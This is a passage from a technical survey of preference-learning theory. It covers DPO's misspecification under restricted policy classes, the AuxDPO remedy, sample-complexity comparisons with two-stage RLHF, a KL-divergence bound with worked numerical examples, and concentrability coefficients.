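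### DPO as a weighted projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyse this case through the rewards that policies imply. By DPO's change of variables, a policy π implies the reward r_π(y) = β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The space of all reward functions has one dimension for every prompt-response pair, but a policy class with d parameters implies only a d-dimensional family of rewards.

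Training is then the same kind of projection that Pukdee and colleagues found for preferences that violate BTL, except that the restriction now lies in the policy. Minimising the DPO loss means choosing the implied reward with the smallest

Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL(σ(r(y) − r(y′)) ‖ σ(r_π(y) − r_π(y′))),

where n(x, y, y′) is the number of times the dataset compares the pair. As before, these counts affect the result only if no implied reward fits every pair.

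### A policy with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and π_ref is the uniform policy at θ = 0. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely. The implied rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant, so each pair calls for a different θ:

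- For A against C, the true difference is 1 and the implied one is βθ, so the best fit is βθ = 1.
- For A against B, the true difference is −1 and the implied one is 2βθ, so the best fit is βθ = −0.5.
- For B against C, the true difference is 2 and the implied one is −βθ, so the best fit is βθ = −2.

If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, βθ is close to 1. At β = 2, θ is then about 0.5, the probability of the best response, B, falls from 0.33 to 0.19, and expected reward falls from 2.00 to 1.88. The labels are accurate, since judges do prefer A to C, but this policy can favour A over C only by also favouring C over B.

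The table gives the result for other datasets at β = 2, where J is again the KL-regularised objective.

| Policy | θ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all A against C | 0.50 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| DPO, nearly all A against B | −0.25 | 0.25, 0.42, 0.33 | 2.09 | 2.05 |
| DPO, nearly all B against C | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 2.42 | 1.89 |
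| DPO, equal counts | −0.21 | 0.27, 0.41, 0.33 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| Two-stage RLHF | −0.33 | 0.23, 0.45, 0.32 | 2.13 | 2.06 |

The four DPO rows differ only in their comparison counts, but the resulting policies fall on both sides of π_ref. Comparing mostly B and C gives the highest expected reward, but it moves the policy so far that J falls below its starting value.

Gopalan and colleagues stress that this failure can occur even with plentiful data and a good optimiser. It also differs from the problem of missing comparisons, because it can occur when the dataset contains all three pairs.

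Equal counts do not always fix the problem. If π_ref has θ = 2, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. DPO with equal counts again lowers θ by 0.21, but B is so rare that most of the probability A loses goes to C. Expected reward falls from 1.90 to 1.88, whereas two-stage RLHF would raise θ to 2.27 and the reward to 1.92.

### Two-stage RLHF in the same class

In the example, a reward model with a free score for each response recovers the rewards 2, 3 and 1, regardless of the counts. The second stage then searches the one-parameter class for the policy that maximises J. At β = 2, that policy has θ = −0.33.

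With an accurate reward, this procedure can't lower the expected reward below π_ref's. The class contains π_ref, whose KL penalty is zero, so the best J in the class is at least π_ref's expected reward. The penalty is never negative, so the chosen policy's expected reward is at least as high as its J. DPO has no such guarantee because its loss doesn't measure the reward of the responses the policy produces.

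### Auxiliary variables

AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, depends on how two-stage RLHF behaves near π_ref. For large β, the RLHF solution moves the parameters by an amount that depends on the reward only through the average of r(y)·∇log π_ref(y|x) under π_ref, where the gradient is with respect to the parameters. Two rewards therefore lead to the same policy if their difference δ satisfies

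E[δ(y)·∇log π_ref(y|x)] = 0.

In the example, the gradients for A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0, so δ must be the same for A and B. The true reward then splits into two parts:

(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1).

A policy in the class can imply the first part, with βθ = −0.5. The second part is a δ that does not affect the RLHF solution.

AuxDPO adds a trainable δ(y) to the implied reward inside the DPO loss and fits both together, subject to the condition on δ. Their sum can match the true reward on every pair, so the comparison counts no longer affect the solution. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the resulting policy approaches the RLHF solution as β grows. At smaller β the gap can be large. In the example, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.25 at β = 2, where the exact RLHF solution is −0.33, and θ = −0.5 at β = 1, where the exact solution is about −1.

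Their experiment with this example used 50 comparisons of A with C and 5 of each remaining pair. The results match β = 1. DPO reached an expected reward of 1.90. IPO and DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalises lowering the probability of preferred responses, both reached 1.97. All three ended below the starting value of 2.00, while AuxDPO reached 2.20. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO reached 2.17, IPO 2.03 and AuxDPO again 2.20. Exact two-stage RLHF at β = 1 would reach about 2.42.

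For language models, AuxDPO uses two auxiliary variables per record and replaces the condition on δ with a penalty. Gopalan and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. One benchmark was MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 exam-style questions with ten options each. The table shows the percentage of questions the 8B model answered correctly. Before preference training, it scored 25.4%.

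| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

They also used RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, to measure how often each model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the other. Training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO improved this accuracy by 32% relative to the starting 8B model, compared with 14% for DPO. For Qwen3 0.6B, accuracy rose 18% with AuxDPO and fell 8% with DPO. On MMLU-Pro, however, IPO improved the 1B model by 14.6%, more than AuxDPO's 12.5%.

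In the test closest to the theory, Gopalan and colleagues limited training to the last quarter, half or three-quarters of the layers, and in some runs to only the last layer or a small adapter inside it. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO in the most restricted runs, as one would expect if the policy class were causing DPO's errors.

The language-model version is nevertheless hard to connect to the proof. The 8B model has more than ten thousand parameters for every response in UltraFeedback's roughly 340,000 pairs, so the gradients for different responses are probably linearly independent. In that case, only δ = 0 would satisfy the condition exactly on the data, and AuxDPO would reduce to DPO. The implementation avoids this by applying the penalty one batch at a time and adding a term that keeps δ away from zero. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra freedom to fit individual records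 rather than from moving towards the RLHF solution.

### When reward learning needs fewer parameters

A reward function may be simpler than the policy that is optimal for it. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares two-stage RLHF and DPO when the reward is linear in d_R features and the policy is log-linear in d_P features, meaning its probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of those features. Labels follow BTL and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The paper measures how far each method's expected reward, without a KL penalty, falls short of the best possible policy's.

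The table gives their bounds for n comparisons, omitting constants, logarithms and factors that depend on how well the data cover the features. K is the KL divergence of the best policy from π_ref.

| True reward | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the features | βK + √(d_R/n) | βK + d_P/(βn) |
| Within ε of a linear reward | βK + √(d_R/n) + ε | βK + d_P/(βn) + min(ε, βK′) |

K′ is the KL divergence of the best log-linear policy from the KL-regularised optimum.

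The 1/β in DPO's bound comes from the identity that a policy's shortfall in J equals β times its KL divergence from the KL-regularised optimum. The error in log-probability equals the error in the implied reward divided by β, and the KL divergence grows with the square of the log-probability error. A squared reward error of about d_P/n therefore gives a shortfall of about β·(d_P/n)/β², or d_P/(βn).

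RLHF can remove the βK term by lowering β towards zero, but DPO cannot, because its other term would grow without limit. Nika and colleagues find that the best β for DPO is of order √(d_P/n), which gives a bound of the same order. Which method has the smaller bound then depends on the number of features. With 100 reward features, 10,000 policy features and a million comparisons, the bounds are about 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO.

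With the same features and the same β, RLHF and DPO fit the same logistic regression to the labels and produce the same policy, provided limits on the size of the weights don't interfere. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, also note that the two need equally many samples in this setting. Nika and colleagues, however, conclude that DPO does better on large samples. With 100 features for both methods and β = 0.1, the data terms are equal at 10,000 comparisons, but at 100,000 they are 0.032 for RLHF and 0.010 for DPO. This apparent crossover must come from the analysis rather than from the methods.

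When the reward is not linear, DPO's apparent advantage in the last row of the table depends on two assumptions. RLHF has an error of ε that more data cannot remove, while Nika and colleagues argue that DPO can shrink its extra term by lowering β as n grows. They assume that K′ stays bounded, but the optimum becomes more extreme as β falls. By the identity above, βK′ is the best log-linear policy's shortfall in J, which vanishes only if that class comes close to the best achievable reward. They also assume that the class contains the KL-regularised optimum. In the one-parameter example it does not, and lowering β makes DPO worse. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, θ is about 1/β, so the policy approaches always answering A as β falls. Always answering A has a reward of 2, although the class contains policies with a reward close to 3.

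### When the reward model is also limited

A reward model is a neural network too, so it may fail to represent the true reward. Shi and colleagues compare the J that RLHF and DPO achieve under the true reward, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

- If only the policy class is too small, RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO may not. Drawing new pairs during training does not always close the gap, even with a sampling rule designed to make online DPO follow the RLHF objective.
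- If only the reward model is too small, DPO finds the optimum and RLHF may not.
- If both are too small and can express the same score differences, they give the same policy. In the one-parameter example, a reward model limited to multiples of (1, −1, 0) would learn DPO's implied reward, and the second stage would return DPO's θ.
- If both are too small and one can express more than the other, either method can win.

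Developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite a 6-billion-parameter reward model used to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. They argue that the policy has the harder task because it must choose each token according to how good the continuations are likely to be, while a reward model only has to judge finished responses.

Suppose a response starts with one of two tokens. After the first, π_ref completes the response with a reward of 2 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise. After the second, the reward is always 1. At β = 1, the first token has a value of log(0.1·e² + 0.9) ≈ 0.49 under the optimal policy, and the second has a value of 1. If π_ref instead reached the reward of 2 in 90% of cases, the first token's value would be 1.91. The rewards of the finished responses are the same in both cases, but the policy has to learn different token values because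 they also depend on π_ref.

This dependence can make DPO need more data than reward learning. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward depends on only k of d features, while the optimal policy's first-token choice depends on nearly all of them. The squared error in the learned reward is of order k·log(d)/n for reward learning and d/n for DPO. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, these rates are about 69/n and 1,000/n.

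The faster rate requires an estimator that limits the number of features it uses, and such estimators are generally hard to compute. The proven rate for the computationally efficient alternative is √(k·log(d)/n). The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least about d². At d = 1,000 and a million comparisons, the efficient estimator's guarantee is 0.008 and DPO's rate is 0.001, so the theorem does not show that practical reward learning beats DPO here.

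Shi and colleagues also ran small experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer and output. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak or when both were. These runs used online DPO, so they do not directly test training on a fixed dataset. Separately, with 1,000 to 9,000 offline comparisons, a reward model recovered the preferences better than DPO's implied reward, especially when data were scarce.

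### Implied rewards on new responses

A model with billions of parameters can probably fit almost any set of margins on a much smaller training set, so the policy class may matter mainly through how the implied reward extends to responses outside the data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implied rewards with explicit reward models, which apply one extra linear layer to the network's hidden state to compute a score. Both start from the same language model and use the same data and loss.

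In one experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer four handwritten responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both types ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

A simplified case with one-token responses explains part of this. The margin between two tokens is the difference between their logits, the network's raw scores, because the normalising constant cancels. Each logit is the dot product of the hidden state and that token's output vector. If the hidden states are fixed, training on a pair changes only the output vectors of its two tokens. The margin between two tokens that never appear in the data stays at zero, so accuracy on them is 50%. An explicit model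 adjusts a single weight vector that applies to every response, so what it learns can carry over to new wording.

The implied reward can rank longer responses less accurately than chance. When two tokens are plausible in similar contexts, raising the probability of one tends to lower the other's. Training can therefore reduce the implied reward of a paraphrase of a preferred response.

Razin and colleagues also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Explicit reward models were usually more accurate than implied rewards on held-out UltraFeedback responses and on versions that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French and Spanish. Implied rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code. Their disadvantage therefore depends on how the new responses differ from the training data.

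An accurate implied reward doesn't guarantee a good policy either. In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Its implied reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than an explicit model's 98.0%, but the model never generated a correct cycle.

### The size of the error in large models

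None of these studies measures how far DPO's policy falls short of the best policy in a large model's class. That would require a known reward and a near-exact solution of the RLHF objective, both of which are hard to obtain for a large network. The largest models that Gopalan et al. and Razin et al. tested have 8 billion parameters.

Shi and colleagues cite larger comparisons that agree with their theory. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that two-stage training could beat DPO when it had a good reward model, while Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO could beat two-stage training that used what Shi and colleagues consider a weak reward model. But besides representing the reward differently, two-stage training samples new responses and uses a different optimiser, so its advantage cannot be attributed to the policy class alone.

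## How close to the benchmark does a small loss bring the policy?

Suppose the policy class contains the benchmark policy π*, which attains the best margin on every pair, but training ends at another policy π, whose population loss is higher by ε. Agarwal and colleagues prove a theorem that converts this gap into a distance between the two policies, KL(π*‖π). This is the average of log[π*(y|x)/π(y|x)] over responses drawn from π*, and it is large when π rarely gives responses that π* gives often. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two policies by at most √(KL/2). If the divergence is 0.02, for example, the probability of any kind of response differs by at most 10 percentage points.

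### The five assumptions

Let Δ(y) = log π(y|x) − log π*(y|x) be the error in a response's log-probability, and let the centred error Δ̄(y) be Δ(y) minus its average under D_y. Let v and v* be the margins of π and π*.

1. **Bounded log-probabilities.** For some number R, |log π(y|x)| and |log µ(y|x)| are at most R/4 for every policy in Π and every response. A margin adds and subtracts four such terms, so it lies between −R and R. The loss on any record is at most B.
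2. **Realizability.** On every pair, v* minimises the expected loss among all margins between −R and R.
3. **Proper loss.** The best margin on a pair is a fixed function g(η) of the preference probability.
4. **Coverage.** For some constant C and every π in Π, E[Δ̄(y)²] with y drawn from π* is at most C times E[Δ̄(y)²] with y drawn from D_y.
5. **Curvature.** For some c > 0 and every π in Π, the loss gap L(π) − L(π*) is at least E[ωℓ′(ωv*)(v − v*)] + (c/2)·E[(v − v*)²].

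Coverage holds if π* is never more than C times as likely as D_y to produce any given response. In the earlier example with three responses, π* is (0.53, 0.29, 0.18), so uniform comparisons give C = 0.53/0.33 ≈ 1.59. Coverage can hold with a smaller C, because it concerns only the errors that policies in Π can make. Curvature holds for any loss whose second derivative is at least c over the range of margins.

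The theorem then reads

E[KL(π*‖π)] ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2)·Cε/c,

where the average is over prompts.

### From the loss gap to errors in log-probability

The first term in the curvature condition cannot be negative. For a fixed pair, the average of ωℓ′(ωv*) over labels is the slope of the expected loss at v*. The slope is zero if v* lies inside the allowed range, and if v* lies at one end, moving inwards cannot lower the loss. Dropping this term leaves

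E[(v − v*)²] ≤ 2ε/c.

The base policy enters v and v* in the same way, so it cancels from their difference:

v − v* = Δ(y) − Δ(y′).

For this reason, the proof covers any base policy. DPO's original argument solves for the reward in terms of π/π_ref, which requires a KL-regularised objective, µ = π_ref and labels that follow BTL. The proof here compares two policies directly, without using a reward. The base policy still helps to determine π*. The theorem does not cover SimPO, whose length normalisation turns the difference into Δ(y)/len(y) − Δ(y′)/len(y′), which controls a different quantity.

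Since y and y′ are independent draws from D_y, expanding the square gives

E[(Δ(y) − Δ(y′))²] = 2·E[Δ̄(y)²].

Each response contributes the variance of Δ and the cross term averages to zero, so the centred error has a mean square of at most ε/c under D_y. Agarwal and colleagues' lemma gives 2ε/c because it equates the mean squared difference between the two responses with the mean squared centred error, omitting the factor of 2 that Wills and colleagues include in a similar step. The coverage condition extends the ε/c bound from the data to the benchmark, so E[Δ̄(y)²] under π* is at most Cε/c.

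### From squared error to KL divergence

A small error in log-probabilities must now become a small divergence. Because Δ̄ and Δ differ only by a constant for each prompt, π(y|x) equals π*(y|x)·exp(Δ̄(y))/Z, where the normalising constant Z is the average of exp(Δ̄(y)) under π*. Taking logarithms and averaging under π* gives an exact formula:

KL(π*‖π) = log Z − E[Δ̄(y)].

Agarwal and colleagues bound the two parts separately. Each part contains a first-order term in Δ̄, and bounding each of these terms by a square root produces the two square roots in the theorem. But the first-order terms are equal and cancel, which gives a shorter bound that is not in their paper.

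1. Let a be the largest value of Δ̄(y). For any t ≤ a, e^t is at most 1 + t + (e^a/2)·t².
2. Averaging this under π* gives Z ≤ 1 + E[Δ̄] + (e^a/2)·E[Δ̄²].
3. Since log(1 + u) ≤ u, log Z is at most E[Δ̄] + (e^a/2)·E[Δ̄²].
4. Subtracting E[Δ̄] leaves KL(π*‖π) ≤ (e^a/2)·E[Δ̄²].

Averaging over prompts and using the previous bound gives

E[KL(π*‖π)] ≤ (e^a/2)·Cε/c.

The first assumption implies a ≤ R, so the right-hand side is at most the last term of the printed theorem. The theorem is therefore true, and its two square roots are unnecessary. R can also be halved, because log-probabilities are never positive, so Δ lies between −R/4 and R/4 and a is at most R/2.

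Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, use a similar cancellation for the KL-regularised objective J. They show that a policy's shortfall in J is at most the variance of its reward error, under a policy between the learned one and the optimum, divided by β. Earlier analyses bounded the shortfall by the error instead of its square. The shortfall in J equals β·KL(π‖π*), the divergence in the opposite direction. Since π gives any response at most e^(R/4) times the probability that π* does, the argument above also bounds KL(π‖π*), with an extra factor of e^(R/4) and with R/2 in place of a.

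If ε shrinks by a factor of 100, the square roots shrink by a factor of 10 and the shorter bound by a factor of 100. However, if C is at least 1, the sum of the two square roots exceeds the last term only when Cε/c is below 16e^(−2R), which is tiny for any realistic R. In practice, most of the improvement comes from replacing R with a.

### A worked example

Suppose training on the three responses stops early, at margins 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6 instead of the best margins 1, 1 and 2. The learned policy is (0.46, 0.31, 0.23). With uniform comparisons, the logistic loss at β = 1 exceeds its minimum by ε = 0.0039. The centred errors are −0.2, 0 and 0.2, so a = 0.2. For margins up to 2, the curvature is c = 0.105. The smallest probability is 0.18, and its logarithm is −1.72, so R must be at least 6.9.

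| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual KL(π*‖π) | 0.012 |
| Shorter bound with a = 0.2 | 0.036 |
| Shorter bound with a = R/2 | 0.91 |
| Printed theorem | 28.9 |

The bound of 0.036 is three times the true value, but a developer could not calculate this bound because a depends on the unknown π*. The shorter bound, which uses only R, gives 0.91. By Pinsker's inequality, that allows a difference of 67 percentage points, while the largest actual difference is 7.

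The exponential factor is not just slack in the proof, because a policy can be far from the benchmark even when coverage is perfect and the loss is close to its minimum. Suppose that D_y equals π*, so that C = 1. Let π* give one response a probability of 1 in 10,000, and let π overrate this response by 12 in log-probability while ranking all others correctly. The mean squared error is only 0.0144, but e¹² is about 163,000, so π gives this response 94% of the time and the divergence is 2.85. If judges are evenly split between this response and the others, the excess logistic loss at β = 1 is 0.001.

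### Curvature of the squared and logistic losses

For the squared loss (z − m)², the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so c = 2. Agarwal and colleagues give c = ½, which does not fit their definition. That value would be right for (βz − 1)² at β = 0.5, the version whose results they plot, because that loss has c = 2β².

For the logistic loss, the second derivative at z is β²·σ(βz)·(1 − σ(βz)). It equals β²/4 at zero and is close to β²·e^(−β|z|) for large margins. At β = 1 it is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. The bound on squared error for a given ε is therefore about 150 times larger at a margin of 10 than at 5.

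Comparing the values of c for two losses can be misleading, because multiplying a loss by 10 multiplies both ε and c by 10. It is fairer to compare the fraction of its curvature at zero that each loss retains as margins grow. In Agarwal and colleagues' summarisation experiment, margins under the logistic loss with µ = π_ref reached about 73. Agarwal and colleagues report a curvature of 0.00066 there, which matches the formula at β = 0.1 without the factor β². This is 1/380 of the curvature at zero, whereas the squared loss has the same curvature at every margin.

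These figures are too pessimistic for many pairs, because they measure the curvature of ℓ at the trained policy's margin. The fifth assumption concerns the expected loss around π*, and it is milder. If 10% of judges prefer the other response, their labels make the expected loss keep rising once the margin is too large, even where each label's loss is almost linear. The table shows the largest c that satisfies the assumption on a single pair at β = 1 when the policy's margin can range from −M to M.

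| M | Smallest second derivative of ℓ | η = 0.5 | η = 0.9 | η = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.145 | 0.046 | 0.0087 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.086 | 0.022 | 0.0030 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.047 | 0.011 | 0.0012 |

For a fixed η, the constant shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M when M is large. It declines exponentially when the judges' log-odds and the margin of π* grow together. The logistic loss is therefore a poor guide mainly on pairs where judges nearly agree. For the squared loss, every entry would be 2.

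The hinge loss fails the assumption on a pair that splits the judges evenly, because its expected loss is flat between −m and m.

### How small ε is after n records

Under realizability, π* has the smallest loss in the class, so ε is at most ε_n, the earlier bound on the gap in loss to the best policy in the class. Agarwal and colleagues put ε_n at order √(B·d/n), but B belongs outside the root because multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the gap by 10. The standard order is B·√(d/n). With this ε_n, the bound on the divergence falls in proportion to 1/√n.

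Curvature can improve the rate. Let G be the steepest slope of the loss. On any record, the losses of π and π* differ by at most G·|v − v*|, so the variance of the difference is at most 2G²ε/c. Policies close to π* are therefore easy to compare with it, and the sampling noise in the comparison is about √(2G²ε/c · d/n). The trained policy can be worse than π* only by an amount that this noise can hide. Setting ε equal to the noise gives, up to constants,

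ε ≈ 2G²·d/(c·n),

so the bound on the divergence now falls in proportion to 1/n. The price is a second factor of 1/c.

Other analyses find the same pattern. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) studies a DPO-type method with finitely many prompts and responses. The squared error in its estimated reward differences falls as 1/N for N records, but grows as e^(R_max), where R_max bounds the rewards. Zhao, Ye and colleagues show that when the target shortfall in J is small, the number of comparisons needed grows in inverse proportion to the shortfall rather than to its square. Their method collects a second round of data from an intermediate policy, so it is not fully offline. Their bound contains e^B, where B is the largest reward, which they attribute to the non-linear link between rewards and preferences. In the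 published version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues call the exponential dependence on R typical of the field, though not ideal.

Wills and colleagues do not assume realizability. They clip each score to a range [−b, b], train a neural network to the minimum of the empirical logistic loss, and prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the network's excess loss is at most the sum of four terms with different causes.

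- **Approximation:** a constant times (L₀·N₀)^(−4s/p), where L₀ and N₀ set the depth and width of the network, s ≤ 1 measures how smooth the best score is, and p is the dimension of the input that encodes the prompt and response.
- **Structure:** one twenty-fourth of the triangle-curl, which is zero when a single score explains the preferences.
- **Estimation:** eight times the Rademacher complexity of the scores, which measures how well the class can fit random labels.
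- **Confidence:** 2·log(1 + e^(2b))·√(log(2/α)/(2n)), an allowance for an unlucky sample.

If the optimiser stops short of the empirical minimum, the shortfall is added to the total.

The approximation term depends on the network's size but not on the number of records. A larger network lowers it but can raise the estimation term, and Wills and colleagues do not say which size is best for a given n. When the input has many dimensions, the approximation term falls very slowly as the network grows. With s = 1 and p = 100, halving it requires L₀·N₀ to grow by a factor of 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

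The confidence term alone limits what the bound can guarantee. It is 0.043 with b = 2, α = 0.05 and UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts as the number of independent records. Even if the other three terms are zero, the earlier inequality between excess loss and accuracy then guarantees only that the policy loses at most 29 percentage points of accuracy. The guarantee on the divergence is weaker still. Clipped scores allow margins of up to 4 on the log-odds scale, and the second derivative at a margin of 4 is 0.018. Dividing 0.043 by this gives 2.4. Since C is at least 1, the bound on the divergence is at least 1.2, so Pinsker's inequality rules out very little.

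The two theorems also guarantee different things. Wills and colleagues' theorem guarantees accuracy only on new pairs from D_y, so it needs no coverage condition. Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee concerns the responses the policy generates, which D_y may rarely produce.

### Relaxing realizability

In an appendix to the published version of their theorem, Agarwal and colleagues replace realizability with the weaker condition that the loss of π* on every pair is within ε′ of the smallest possible. Both π and π* are then close to the best margins, and therefore to each other. With the factor of 2 for independent responses, the mean squared centred error under D_y is at most 2(ε + 2ε′)/c.

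Their proof uses only the average of ε′ over pairs, so Wills and colleagues' approximation and structure terms can replace that average. If preferences form a cycle, however, neither ε′ nor the bound shrinks as more data are collected.

This can be needlessly pessimistic. Let π* be the policy in the class with the smallest population loss, whether or not it is best on each pair. Suppose the scores log[π(y|x)/µ(y|x)] allowed by the class form a convex set, up to a constant for each prompt, as they do for log-linear policies. Moving the scores in a straight line from those of π* towards those of π cannot lower the loss, so the first term in the curvature condition is still non-negative on average. The rest of the proof then holds with ε′ = 0 for any convex loss with enough curvature. For IPO on BTL labels, where no policy attains the best margin on every pair, this π* is the policy based on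 Borda scores.

However, π* now depends, as the Borda scores do, on which pairs the dataset compares, and the theorem does not justify preferring one such benchmark to another. The argument also does not cover neural networks, because the scores they can represent do not form a convex set.

### Checking the assumptions on a dataset

A developer can check by calculation whether the loss is proper. The proof doesn't use this assumption, which serves only to explain what π* means. The curvature of the loss can also be calculated from the range of margins, and a developer can measure margins on held-out pairs. The milder constants in the table also require η.

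A bound on log-probabilities is easy to measure, but the resulting R is too large to be useful for long texts. A response of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a log-probability of −100, so R is at least 400 and even the shorter bound has a factor of e²⁰⁰. Bounding margins is more promising. If all margins of π and π* lie between −M and M, a is at most 2M. With µ = π_ref, the margins can be small even when the texts are long. But DPO does not enforce such a limit. Zhao, Ye and colleagues note that a developer can clip the output of a reward model but that direct methods have no equivalent. Wills and colleagues' clipped scores define a policy, but its normalising constant is a sum over every possible response.

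Realizability is hard to check because the test requires η for all three pairs among the same three responses. One label per pair does not reveal η, so the test needs repeated judgements. Wills and colleagues leave estimators of the triangle-curl to future work. An indirect test is to train a model that reads both responses together. If its held-out loss is clearly lower than the policy's, the policy cannot represent some of the preferences, but the test does not show whether the limit comes from the network or from giving each response a single score.

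Coverage involves π*, which is unknown. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate a related quantity for one response at a time. It measures how far two reward functions can disagree on that response when they nearly agree on the data. With finitely many prompts and responses, it is one over the frequency of the prompt-response pair in the data. For rewards that are linear in some features φ, it is φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. The paper also cites heuristics for neural networks. A developer could compute this quantity for responses from the trained policy. High values would be a warning, but low values would not prove that the data cover π*, since the trained policy may differ from π*.

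The proof relies heavily on the two responses in a pair being independent, and this assumption is easier to check. Suppose a prompt has four responses, equally likely under both π* and D_y, but the dataset compares only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. A policy with probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) has the same margins as π* on every compared pair, so ε = 0, but the divergence is 0.22. The failure comes entirely from the pairing, since every response appears in the data as often as π* would produce it. Always comparing two different responses does not cause this problem, because leaving out identical pairs only raises the average squared difference. A developer can therefore check whether the recorded comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt without knowing η or π*.

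## What can be learned about responses the dataset does not cover?

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and π_ref gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset compares only the first two, and judges prefer the first to the second with probability 2/3. Training might end at the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) or at (0.06, 0.03, 0.91). Under both, the first response is twice as likely as the second, so the margin is log 2 ≈ 0.69, which minimises the expected logistic loss at β = 1. Any loss that depends only on margins is therefore the same for both policies. But if the third response is gibberish, the first policy produces gibberish 10% of the time and the second 91% of the time.

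More labels for the same pair cannot distinguish these policies. In two-stage RLHF, the records also don't constrain the reward model's score for the third response. Settling either one requires a constraint from outside the records, such as a penalty for moving away from π_ref or an assumption that similar responses have similar rewards.

### Concentrability for one policy and for all policies

Theorists measure how well a dataset represents a policy with a concentrability coefficient. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the average ratio of the policy's probabilities to those of the comparison distribution. For one prompt,

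C(π) = Σ_y π(y)² / D_y(y).

C(π) equals 1 when π is D_y and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare in the data. Other papers use the largest ratio π(y)/D_y(y), which is never smaller than C(π).

Let D_y be (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), so that the third response is rare but present. Then C is 1.12 for the policy (0.67, 0.33, 0), 83 for the policy (0.06, 0.03, 0.91), and 100 for the policy that always gives the third response.

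A guarantee has single-policy concentrability if the error relative to a benchmark π* depends only on C(π*). Such a guarantee bounds how much worse the trained policy can be than any policy the data cover well. These policies include D_y itself, so the trained policy cannot be much worse than the source of the data. An all-policy guarantee depends on the largest C(π) in the class, even when the data cover the benchmark well. If the class contains every possible policy, this maximum is one over the smallest probability in D_y, an extremely large number for texts.

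The previous section's main theorem effectively assumes coverage of the whole policy class, although its only explicit coverage assumption is for π*. It also assumes bounded log-probabilities, and under those bounds, covering π* covers the whole class up to a factor of e^(R/4). The theorem's factor of e^R replaces an explicit whole-class coverage condition.

### Why plain DPO depends on all policies

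With limited data, some rare responses look good by luck. Suppose 1,000 rare responses each appear in eight comparisons with a common response, and each has a true win probability of 30%. About 11 of them will win at least six of their eight comparisons. A BTL model fitted to six wins out of eight scores the rare response 1.10 above the common one, although its true score is 0.85 below. At β = 0.1, DPO's target policy multiplies the rare response's probability relative to the common response by about 59,000. The policy therefore moves towards the rare response with the luckiest results, even if the common response is well covered.

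Huang and colleagues credit Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) with showing that, for log-linear policies, the performance of both DPO and the usual two-stage method scales with all-policy concentrability.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO can fail even when it has learned the rewards of the covered responses almost perfectly. Its example has three responses, and π_ref gives the third zero probability.

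1. Song and colleagues assume that the mean squared error of DPO's implied reward under π_ref is at most ε.
2. They choose a policy whose implied reward is too low by √ε on both covered responses.
3. Relative to the KL-regularised optimum, this multiplies both probabilities by e^(−√ε/β), so they no longer add up to 1. The remainder goes to the third response.
4. Since π_ref never produces that response, the KL divergence from π_ref is infinite and the objective J is −∞.

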